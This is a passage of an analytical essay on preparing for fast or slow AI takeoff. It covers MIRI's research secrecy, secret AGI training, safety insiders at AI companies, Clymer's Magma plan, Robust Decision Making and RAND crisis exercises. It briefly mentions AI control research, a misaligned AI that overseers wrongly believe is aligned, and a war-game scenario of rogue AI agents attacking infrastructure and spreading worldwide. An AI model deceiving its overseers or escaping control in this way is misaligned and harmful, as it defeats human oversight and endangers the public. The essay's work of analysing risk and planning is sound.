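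The value of that last recommendation depends on takeoff speed. Suppose promoting open models gains g points if takeoff is gradual and loses l points if it is sudden. It then raises expected value only if the probability of a sudden takeoff is below g/(g + l). If the loss would be ten times the gain, the threshold is about 9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability, but their advice makes sense only if a sudden takeoff is unlikely, the loss would be modest, or governments could reverse the policy in time. Reversing it would be difficult because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

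### The reply, and what both sides accept

The AI Futures Project argued that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. It was objecting to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had set aside catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that its true probability might be zero, and had contrasted it with nuclear war. But forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, though there is no precise model of how that might happen. The AI Futures Project compared their position with that of people who thought in early March 2020 that a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative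 to prepare for.

It also denied supporting a ban on open models that leaves large companies alone. It favors rules for the leading companies, or an agreement with China, and predicts that these would reduce the concentration of power. This removes part of the conflict, because a limit on how fast a company may automate its research barely hinders a hospital's security staff unless they need the newest models to keep up with attackers.

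In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. They conceded that short-term restrictions might help defenders prepare. The value of that delay depends on takeoff speed, since three months is about 3 percent of an eight-year takeoff but half of a six-month one.

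In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground with *AI 2027* was hard to find. Two months later, they and three of the people behind that scenario published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides supported independent audits, whistleblower protections, alignment research and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own, that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

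Some of their shared forecasts are already in doubt. In the statement, both sides thought AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The policy proposals don't depend on those dates, though, and Narayanan has acknowledged that he could be wrong. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously.

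Further evidence may narrow the remaining disagreement. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values.

Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2026 that even the proposals both camps support had not yet led to concrete federal action. They suspect that resilience gets neglected because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government handles badly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. If so, governments may favour restrictions because they are easier to impose, even where officials are not especially worried about superintelligence.

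## Secrecy and insider positions as insurance against a sudden takeoff

Research groups and individuals can prepare for a sudden takeoff without a government. A group can stop publishing its findings, and an engineer who worries about AI can take a job at the company most likely to build it. People defend both as prudent even if a sudden takeoff is unlikely, just as it is prudent to insure a house that will probably never burn down.

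The comparison suggests a test. Let p be the probability of a sudden takeoff, B what the precaution gains if one happens (after its costs), and C what it costs if takeoff is gradual. The precaution raises expected value if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(B + C)

If B is 20 points and C is 5, a sudden takeoff has to be more than 20 percent likely. But if the planner could recognise a gradual takeoff early and cancel after losing only 1 point, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent. Whether she can cancel may therefore matter as much as the yearly premium. (This treats p as fixed, though either precaution might change it.)

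### MIRI stops publishing

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, in 2000. By 2018 its main work was what it called deconfusion, making ideas such as "optimization" clear enough to reason about without talking nonsense. As part of this work, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers step by step to reduce errors. It hoped to find a method whose results people could understand and control.

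In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018). Staff would keep most results inside MIRI unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares feared that a theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas carry no such risk, such as interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers and makes computations more trustworthy but not faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind of idea MIRI would find, so he favoured long delays before publication.

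He also expected secrecy to speed up the work. Researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to check each idea for danger first. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations. The evidence for these benefits came from MIRI's own staff.

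The policy was limited insurance against a sudden takeoff. Withholding an idea helps only if publishing it would have added to the danger. Soares noted that this was less likely if timelines were short, because developers would then reach human-level AI with existing methods before MIRI's ideas could influence them. His point was about timelines, but it implies that the policy offered little protection against a sudden takeoff that came soon, beyond any speedup in safety research from working in private.

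Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and that people elsewhere would lose the chance to build on its results. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw some use in the policy, if only because it would produce data on its consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

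In 2018, Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he said the part that had most excited him had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff left.

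In 2018, Soares said that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and was better suited to research than outreach. In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and more hopeful about governments. It also now considered candour a good default when explaining its views.

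The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails in public too. But other researchers can learn from a failure only if they know what the group tried. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did or didn't work. If the theory was wrong, an outside critic might have noticed before the staff had worked on it for three years. It is also hard to see how secrecy helped. The AI now speeding up research at Anthropic came from neural networks, the approach MIRI wanted to replace, so MIRI's unpublished ideas were probably never close to causing a takeoff.

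Secrecy is easier to cancel, because a group can publish a secret result later but can't make a published one secret again. Soares counted this flexibility as a benefit. He admitted that the benefit shrinks the longer the group waits, because others have less time to use the result and may waste effort rediscovering it. A group that ends its secrecy also can't recover the criticism it missed.

### Building advanced AI in secret

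A company that hides a powerful system takes a different risk from a group that hides a theory. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, once thought openness about advanced AI would intensify the race to build it. By April 2025 he had changed his mind, as he explained in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after first achieving it. He expected them to hide human-level AI for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and government intervention. Meanwhile, they would use it to build better systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely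 result was a misaligned AI that this group believed was aligned. If the AI was aligned, the same few people might hold unprecedented power, and even well-meaning ones would be tempted to abuse it.

He no longer thought secrecy would prevent much racing, because rivals would already be going nearly as fast as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. This second argument is less convincing for rival American companies, which may be worse at spying than a state.

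Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which companies would secure their models against theft but tell the public what their best internal systems could do. They would also publish their safety case, the argument that a system will not cause a disaster, and let their own staff criticise it openly. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the safety cases and the models. He accepted that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but thought the benefits were worth it.

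His figures suggest that this kind of secrecy is worst in a sudden takeoff. If a company hides its progress for nine months, a six-month takeoff could be over before outsiders hear of it. In an eight-year takeoff, the same delay would cover about 9 percent of the takeoff, and outsiders could still find mistakes afterwards. This argument is compatible with Soares's worry about dangerous ideas, because a company can publish test results and a safety case without explaining how to build the system.

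### Ten people on the inside

If a company kept its takeoff secret, only people who already worked there could do much about it. The company would have only a few months to hire and train new safety staff, and outsiders might not know they were needed.

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a rushed developer that does not take misalignment seriously but employs ten people who do. They could collect evidence of danger, add safeguards and try to make a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the work. They would have little influence within the company, so their safeguards would have to use few resources and cause colleagues almost no trouble, so that leaving them alone would be easier than firing them. Shlegeris argued that ten such people could substantially reduce the risk, and he wanted every major developer to have some.

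He expected this situation mainly if timelines were short, which is separate from takeoff speed. He also thought most people worried about catastrophe would be outside the company, so they should now develop methods that the ten could adopt on a small budget.

Readers questioned how much the ten could do. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3 percent of the company's computing power. One commenter put the figure nearer 0.3 percent, which they still thought was enough for useful research, but they also thought that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work. Others warned that the company might stop hiring people with such concerns, or run its most advanced project with a small trusted group.

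The small trusted group that Kokotajlo expects in a takeoff is the most serious problem for the insurance argument. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers moves 50 of them to a secret project. If it picked them at random, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten insiders was among them. But managers who feared leaks or delays would probably choose people less likely to object, so the insider positions might not help in the scenario they were meant for.

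### The cost of joining

Chughtai (2025) set out the considerations in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* before starting such a job. Insiders can work on unreleased models and get their ideas into the company's systems more directly, which matters most when time is short. But each company building human-level AI may bring it closer, and may use safety research for publicity or to improve its products. In a gradual takeoff, an insider might help the company in these ways for years.

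The tradeoff also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. Chughtai noted that many more people want to join these safety teams than the companies can hire. If the next candidate is almost as good, an insider adds little protection and gives the company little extra help, but the work she would have done outside the company may go undone.

With enough time, that outside work could be worth more. METR, Apollo Research and government institutes test companies' models and can publicly challenge the companies' decisions. AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even when an AI is trying to cause it, began at the non-profit Redwood Research, and companies took it up later. A gradual takeoff would give such organisations years to grow, if enough skilled people were willing to work for them.

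People who join a company may also change their minds. Chughtai expected most employees' views to drift towards those of the people around them, though he acknowledged that this might make their views more accurate. Pay adds to the pressure, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could rarely sell their shares and had to stay for a time to receive all of them. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

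An insider position is harder to leave than it looks, because someone who has come to share the company's outlook may never see a reason to resign. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see Anthropic's shares lose value, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when his evaluation of the company's AI might show that it was unsafe to release.

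The record of insiders' influence is mixed. Many safety-focused employees left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. Employees had shown considerable power the year before, but they used it to bring Altman back after the board dismissed him. Over the same period, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours became more concerned about jobs at leading AI companies. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024), it still judged them a good idea for some people, depending on the role, the company and the person.

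In July 2026 insiders acted together on a much larger scale. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 employees of leading AI companies among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed too. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI that also backed the aim. The letter shows that many insiders will speak publicly when their leaders agree with them, but Shlegeris's ten insiders would have to influence leaders who disagreed.

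### Clymer's plan for a whole company

The insider strategy might work better if the whole company were committed to safety. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only goal is to prevent AI systems or a small group of people from overpowering democratic governments.

Clymer assumes that Magma is within a few months of the best AI developers, that AI can automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within a year. He also assumes that Magma doesn't know how hard it will be to make AI safe.

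Until AI makes software research more than three times as fast, Magma develops its AI at almost full speed and accepts no safety measure that would slow it by more than about 5 percent. Clymer reasoned that the systems would not yet be very dangerous, that rivals would not slow down if Magma did, and that better AI would bring money, influence and help with research. Magma spends most of its safety budget preparing for later by warning people about the danger, getting ready to use AI for safety research and developing security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models. If AI made safety research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma would get more than six years' worth of progress, but Clymer thought an unprepared company would waste much of it.

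Once AI passes the threefold mark, Magma chooses among three ways to finish:

- If other developers might agree to a long pause, it pursues one.
- If they won't and Magma is still among the leaders, it hands its research over to AI systems that are at least as capable and trustworthy as its staff.
- If it is falling decisively behind, it gives up the race and spends what it has left on safety research and on persuading governments to act. Clymer called this self-destruction.

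Clymer held the last two rules only weakly. The plan is still more like an insurance contract than most arguments for joining a company are, because it specifies a scenario, a downside and several ways to leave.

In practice, it is hard to tell when the trigger has been reached. Clymer, who called the threefold figure fairly arbitrary, guessed that reaching it would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's findings at Anthropic could mean a speed-up of 1.7 times or only 1.3 times, so a company in Anthropic's position that had adopted the plan would not know whether it had reached the trigger.

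A company can also easily postpone its exit. Clymer argued that a company among the leaders loses little by staying in the race, since it can always self-destruct later. The same argument would apply at the next review, and by then the managers making the decision would have spent years trying to stay ahead. Quitting might also achieve little. One reader guessed that if the leading company shut down and warned the others, there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the most important of them would listen, and that they would ignore a warning from a company that was behind.

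If takeoff turned out to be gradual, Magma would have spent years helping to bring advanced AI closer in order to have influence during an explosion that never came. Its security work and safety tests would still be useful. But Clymer set aside the possibility that progress would stall, so the plan includes no way for a company to change course if it passes the threefold mark and no explosion follows.

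### Whether prudence can excuse any outcome

A research project that fails may still have been a good bet, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down wasn't foolish to insure it. Speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing.

The employee may be right, but almost any failure can be defended in the same way. If takeoff is gradual, a defender of secrecy or insider jobs can say the precaution was still worth taking. If takeoff is sudden and goes badly, she can say things would have been worse without the precaution. She is then like Savage's man, who replaces his ladder whatever the test results.

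A series of bets is easier to judge than a single one. Suppose a group gives each of its projects a 20 percent chance of success. One failure is almost no evidence about its judgement. If the estimates are right and the projects are independent, ten failures in a row would happen about 11 percent of the time, and 20 in a row about 1 percent. The employee said that MIRI's estimates of its chances seemed fairly accurate. To check this, an outsider would need the estimates made before each project began and a list of the results. A donor in the same discussion complained of having too little information about MIRI's work and spending to judge it. The employee replied that the main reason for this was MIRI's wish to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, rather than secrecy.

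MIRI deserves some credit because it listed the drawbacks of secrecy in advance and admitted within about two years that its most important project had largely failed. But Soares had not said in 2018 how little progress would count as failure, or what would lead MIRI to publish by default again. Anyone who defends secrecy or insider positions as insurance should say at the start what would count as failure and what would lead them to change course. The entries below are illustrative.

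| Term | Withholding research | Taking a job at a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering scenario | Developers could use this idea to remove a known obstacle to AI improving itself | AI does most of the company's research, and the safety team can still delay or change a training run |
| Premium | Criticism, recruits and collaborators that the group loses each year | Extra progress that the company makes because of her, and the outside work she gives up |
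| Exit condition | The group publishes after two years unless an outside reviewer finds a specific danger | She leaves if the company denies her team access to its strongest internal model for three months |

Writing the terms down can reveal a bad policy before it does harm. If a safety researcher can't name a decision she could change during a six-month takeoff, her job offers no insurance against one, although it may be worth taking for other reasons. She should also ask somebody with no stake in the company to judge whether the exit condition has been met, because she may own shares she would lose by leaving.

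## Methods and exercises for finding plans that work in many scenarios

Government officials planning for AI takeoff may disagree about how AI development works, how likely each kind of takeoff is and which outcomes would be worst. Decision researchers call this deep uncertainty. RAND researchers developed Robust Decision Making for such cases, and water agencies have used it to test their long-term supply plans. Analysts using this method start with a plan and look for the circumstances in which it would fail, whereas in a conventional analysis they first get people to agree on the probabilities and then work out the best plan.

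### Testing one plan against many scenarios

Analysts first ask officials what they want to achieve, what they could do and which facts they are unsure of. The analysts then build a model that connects these and use it to test a proposed plan, often thousands of times, with different assumptions about the uncertain facts each time. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again.

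Suppose a government wants a working AI regulator before takeoff ends, and plans to start building one when takeoff begins. It is unsure of three things:

- Takeoff could last anywhere from six months to ten years, in half-year steps.
- Building the regulator could take one, two, three or four years.
- Officials could notice the start of takeoff at once, six months late or a year late.

These give 240 scenarios (20 × 4 × 3). The plan fails whenever the delay plus the building time is longer than the takeoff, which happens in 60 of them. All the failures are in takeoffs shorter than five years, and 41 are in takeoffs of two years or less. In a realistic model with dozens of uncertain facts, analysts use software to find such patterns. They want a description of the failures that is accurate but simple enough for officials to use.

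The government could revise the plan by passing the law and hiring a core staff now, so that only six months of work remain when takeoff begins.

| Takeoff length | Scenarios | Waiting plan succeeds | Early-start plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or less | 48 | 7 (15%) | 36 (75%) |
| More than two years | 192 | 173 (90%) | 192 (100%) |
| All | 240 | 180 (75%) | 228 (95%) |

In the 12 remaining failures, takeoff lasts a year or less and officials notice it too late. The next revision should improve monitoring, because building the regulator even faster would help less.

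The last step is to compare the advantages and drawbacks of each version. Suppose officials would choose the early start only if it raised the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. If the scenarios within each group are equally likely, it adds about 60 points in takeoffs of two years or less and 10 points in longer ones. The early start is then worthwhile if the probability of a takeoff of two years or less is above 20 percent. Officials who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on the plan if their estimates are all above 20 percent or all below it.

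In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for low-emission technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures, all of which matched the economic record of the previous half-century but differed by up to tenfold in projected emissions. A combination of taxes and subsidies performed well across these futures.

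### Good enough in most scenarios

A maximin planner could not choose between the two regulator plans, because both fail in the worst scenario, a six-month takeoff that officials notice a year late. An expected-value planner would need a probability for every scenario to choose between them. Users of Robust Decision Making often look instead for a plan that does well enough in as many scenarios as possible, a rule that philosophers call robust satisficing.

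"Well enough" often means that the plan's regret stays below some limit. The mixed plan, C, has a regret of 8 points in a sudden takeoff and 6 in a gradual one. With a limit of 10 points, C is good enough in both, while plans A and B are each good enough in only one. With a limit of 5, C is good enough in neither, so A and B look better. Officials have to choose the limit themselves, and, as with minimax regret, adding another option can change which plans are good enough.

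In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people are quietly relying on probabilities. The regulator example gives some reason to think so. The waiting plan succeeds in 75 percent of the scenarios, but it would have succeeded in 15 percent if the analysts had considered only takeoffs of up to two years, and in 88 percent if they had gone up to 20 years. The plan is the same each time, and the percentage means little unless the scenarios are about equally likely.

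Analysts can reduce this problem by reporting where a plan fails instead of how often. The waiting plan usually fails in takeoffs of two years or less, and adding longer takeoffs doesn't change that finding. But someone still has to decide whether such short takeoffs are credible enough to include.

Mogensen and Thorstad also asked why a planner should settle for a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the most robust one, and considered arguments from decision theory and voting theory. Counting the scenarios in which a plan does well enough resembles approval voting, in which people may approve of several candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. The comparison is imperfect because scenarios, unlike voters, do not have an equal claim to be heard. A more practical defence of settling is that officials who could never agree on the best plan may still agree that a particular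 plan is acceptable.

### Signposts and triggers

A plan can also work in more scenarios if people change it as they learn. In adaptive planning, officials identify the assumptions that must be true for the plan to work. For the waiting plan, the most important one is that takeoff will last several years. Officials can then try to make that assumption come true, for example by negotiating limits on the pace of development, and prepare a fallback. They also choose a signpost, which is something to monitor, and a trigger, which is the level at which they will change the plan.

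Sarma and colleagues suggest other triggers besides the automation of more than half of AI research, including AI completing several-week software projects without help. They also recommend basing different decisions on different evidence. Help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, but safety and security measures need to be based on what AI systems can do, which may become clear much earlier.

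A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent, which means the ratio of that work to the rest doubled about once a month. If the ratio kept doubling monthly, the share would rise from 50 to 90 percent in about three months. A government that waited for the 50 percent mark would have time to activate an existing plan but not to write one. A trigger at 10 percent would give the government about six months before the share reached 90 percent, but the government would more often act on progress that later stalled.

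Sarma and colleagues concede that watching and adjusting may be unrealistic if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, because officials might have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is clear. Their point is about timelines, but it applies at least as strongly to a sudden takeoff. They also note that AI companies hold the most informative figures and may not want to publish them.

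### Proposals and pilots for AI

Robust Decision Making seems well suited to planning for AI takeoff, but so far people have done little more than propose using it. Advocates have suggested simulating developers, users and regulators as agents that each follow their own rules, then testing policies in the simulation. A 2026 proposal describes an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy that would adapt it for them. These advocates knew of nobody who had applied the full method to AI governance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which treats AI governance as a problem of complex systems, calls simulation one of the field's most underused tools.

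*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller exercise, a one-day workshop that RAND's own centre for deep-uncertainty methods helped to run in June 2024. The 12 participants, who included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, imagined a desirable world in 2045 and worked backwards to the steps that might lead there, using historical cases such as the spread of electricity. They ran no simulations and deliberately set aside catastrophes, so the workshop offers little guidance on preparing for a sudden takeoff. Lempert and colleagues called it a pilot and recommended that later workshops use more detailed scenarios and more data. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for deep-uncertainty methods in a rapidly changing world.

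Most other models of AI policy address different questions. Root, for example, worked out what the United States and China would do if each pursued its own interests, but did not test one plan against thousands of possible futures. Analysts could test policies with the AI Futures Project's model, which simulates many futures, but the group uses it mainly to forecast dates.

The lack of data on AI takeoff is a serious obstacle. Robalino and Lempert could reject any simulated future that did not fit 50 years of economic history, and they assumed that new technology would never spread faster than the fastest rates already observed. A similar limit on AI progress could exclude a sudden takeoff before the analysis began. Without such a limit, analysts have to decide how fast a takeoff could credibly be, which people already disagree about.

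### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has learned more about AI crises from its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to an imaginary crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly human-level AI.) The participants, who often play senior US officials advising the president, discuss the crisis, learn how it has developed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Notetakers record which judgements the participants' decisions depended on and what the participants wished they had prepared. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total in the hundreds.

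*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power systems and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack and are spreading around the world.

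The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to stop it spreading. They thought the government could hardly do both. But they found some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

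The players had no plan for such an attack and no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin. They also did not know which machines the government could shut down without shutting down everything. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so widely, so most of the useful work had to happen before the crisis.

In another scenario, US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached that level and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of this exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. Those who expected a lasting advantage for the first country to reach human-level AI favoured a more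 aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups wanted a way to check the technical claims, but the government had none.

RAND has since run exercises on other kinds of crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now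 has.

These results are useful for identifying missing information and plans. They are weak evidence of what real officials would do, because the players knew that nobody would die and that the crisis would be over in two hours. They provide no evidence of how likely the crises are. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to explore a poorly understood problem.

The exercises also can't show which preparations work at different takeoff speeds. The crises in the two 2025 reports take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that has otherwise barely changed, and the players have to react within days. With so little time, they predictably wanted plans ready in advance. To compare takeoff speeds, RAND could give similar groups the same crisis with different amounts of time, such as six months and six years, and see which requests players made in both versions.

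### Keeping options open

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026) proposes a strategy for many possible futures. It describes seven possible approaches to advanced AI and, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States preserve its "Freedom of Action" because nobody yet knows which approach will turn out best.

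| Approach | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with other countries, including China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing, incident reporting and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above agreed limits that each side can verify |
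| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

The choice depends on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI becomes so dangerous that its benefits no longer justify the risk
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
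- whether people can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad

For example, a moratorium needs cooperation, while deterrence needs a workable means of suppression. Takeoff speed affects several of the items on the list, although it is not listed itself. A sudden takeoff would bring the danger closer and make a decisive lead more likely.

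To keep its options open, the United States would invest in AI safety and ways to share AI's benefits. It would also learn to monitor advanced AI and verify agreements, reform its security agencies, and help citizens and companies respond to crises. The first two aims develop an argument that Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) had made six months earlier in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*: people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible.

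Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses that all this would cost a lot of money. In the example with plans A, B and C, suppose a government could wait until it knew which takeoff was coming and then adopt A or B at full strength. It would score 30 in a sudden takeoff and 80 in a gradual one, compared with 22 and 74 for the mixed plan. This flexibility is therefore worth at most 8 points in a sudden takeoff and 6 in a gradual one. If the expense of keeping both plans ready outweighs that gain, the government should adopt the mixed plan now.

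Waiting helps less if the warning is imperfect. With an indicator that is right nine times in ten, waiting gains 5.5 points in a sudden takeoff and 3 in a gradual one. If a late start also reduced A's score in a sudden takeoff from 30 to 20, waiting would yield only 18.5 points there, less than the mixed plan. A government that keeps its options open without saying when it will choose could easily end up in this position, and would look prudent until takeoff began. The strategy needs a deadline or a trigger for each option that would expire.

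Some options are also hard to keep open together. If the United States prepared to destroy foreign AI programmes, it might find it harder to persuade China to develop AI jointly. Frelinger and Mueller avoid much of this conflict because their strategy, AGI Rideout, relies on resilience and defence. They drew on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they also want to preserve long-term options. But their measures leave fewer ways to slow AI down if it proves too dangerous to build.

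*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, an earlier RAND paper (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), compared six model strategies and ended with several "no-regret" steps to take first. Such steps are the least controversial kind of plan that works in many scenarios, since a government can take them without deciding which strategy is right. But they don't settle harder choices, such as whether a government should halt its own most advanced AI work.

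### Two tests for a plan

A simpler check is whether a plan meets the two requirements that Mowshowitz set for a plan in November 2026: it should not assume more time than 2027 might allow, and it should have a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

Both tests concern timelines, but planners can adapt them to takeoff speed by asking whether a plan would still help if takeoff lasted six months and whether it would still make sense after five years of gradual progress. The regulator's waiting plan fails the first test in every scenario, because building takes at least a year. A company that spent all its money preparing for an emergency expected within months would fail the second.

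If planners apply the first test strictly, it is close to maximin and may rule out every plan. Mowshowitz wrote that he had not seen any plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and he concluded that people need more time. A weaker version of the test requires only that a plan do some good in the shortest credible takeoff, even if success remains unlikely.

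It would also be a mistake to require every project to pass both tests. A book that takes five years to influence anyone fails the first test, and an emergency response plan for 2027 may fail the second. A foundation that funds both projects can pass both tests, just as Ord's town can prepare an evacuation while it builds earthworks against the lava.

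## Which preparations are useful at every takeoff speed

A foundation or government that funds several projects needs to know what each one would contribute at each takeoff speed. It can ask five questions about a preparation. How much good would it do if takeoff were sudden? How much if takeoff were gradual? What would it cost if nobody ever needed it? How long does it take to build? And does it make a sudden takeoff more likely or less likely? If people finish the preparation in time, the answers fit into one formula:

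net gain = p × B_s + (1 − p) × B_g − C + Δp × (V_s − V_g)

Here p is the probability of a sudden takeoff once the preparation exists, and Δp is how much the preparation changed that probability. B_s and B_g are the preparation's benefits in a sudden and a gradual takeoff, C is its cost, and V_s and V_g are how well each takeoff would go without it. If both benefits are larger than the cost and the preparation doesn't make a sudden takeoff more likely, it is worth having however likely a sudden takeoff is. If a sudden takeoff leaves too little time to build the preparation, B_s is zero or close to it.

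The last term can matter a lot. The mixed plan is worth 22 points if takeoff is sudden and 74 if it is gradual, so a preparation that made a sudden takeoff one percentage point less likely would gain about half a point from that alone.

### "No regret" actions and bets

In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) called an action "no regret" if it would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He had supported four such actions: building up outside organisations that test AI, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and power generation, and improving security at the leading AI companies.

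He contrasted these with bets on short timelines, which people would regret if AI came later than they expected. His examples were compulsory testing before release, security strict enough to make working at an AI company unpleasant, and loud public warnings about particular misuses. The warnings might give criminals ideas, and if the misuses didn't happen, people might ignore later warnings.

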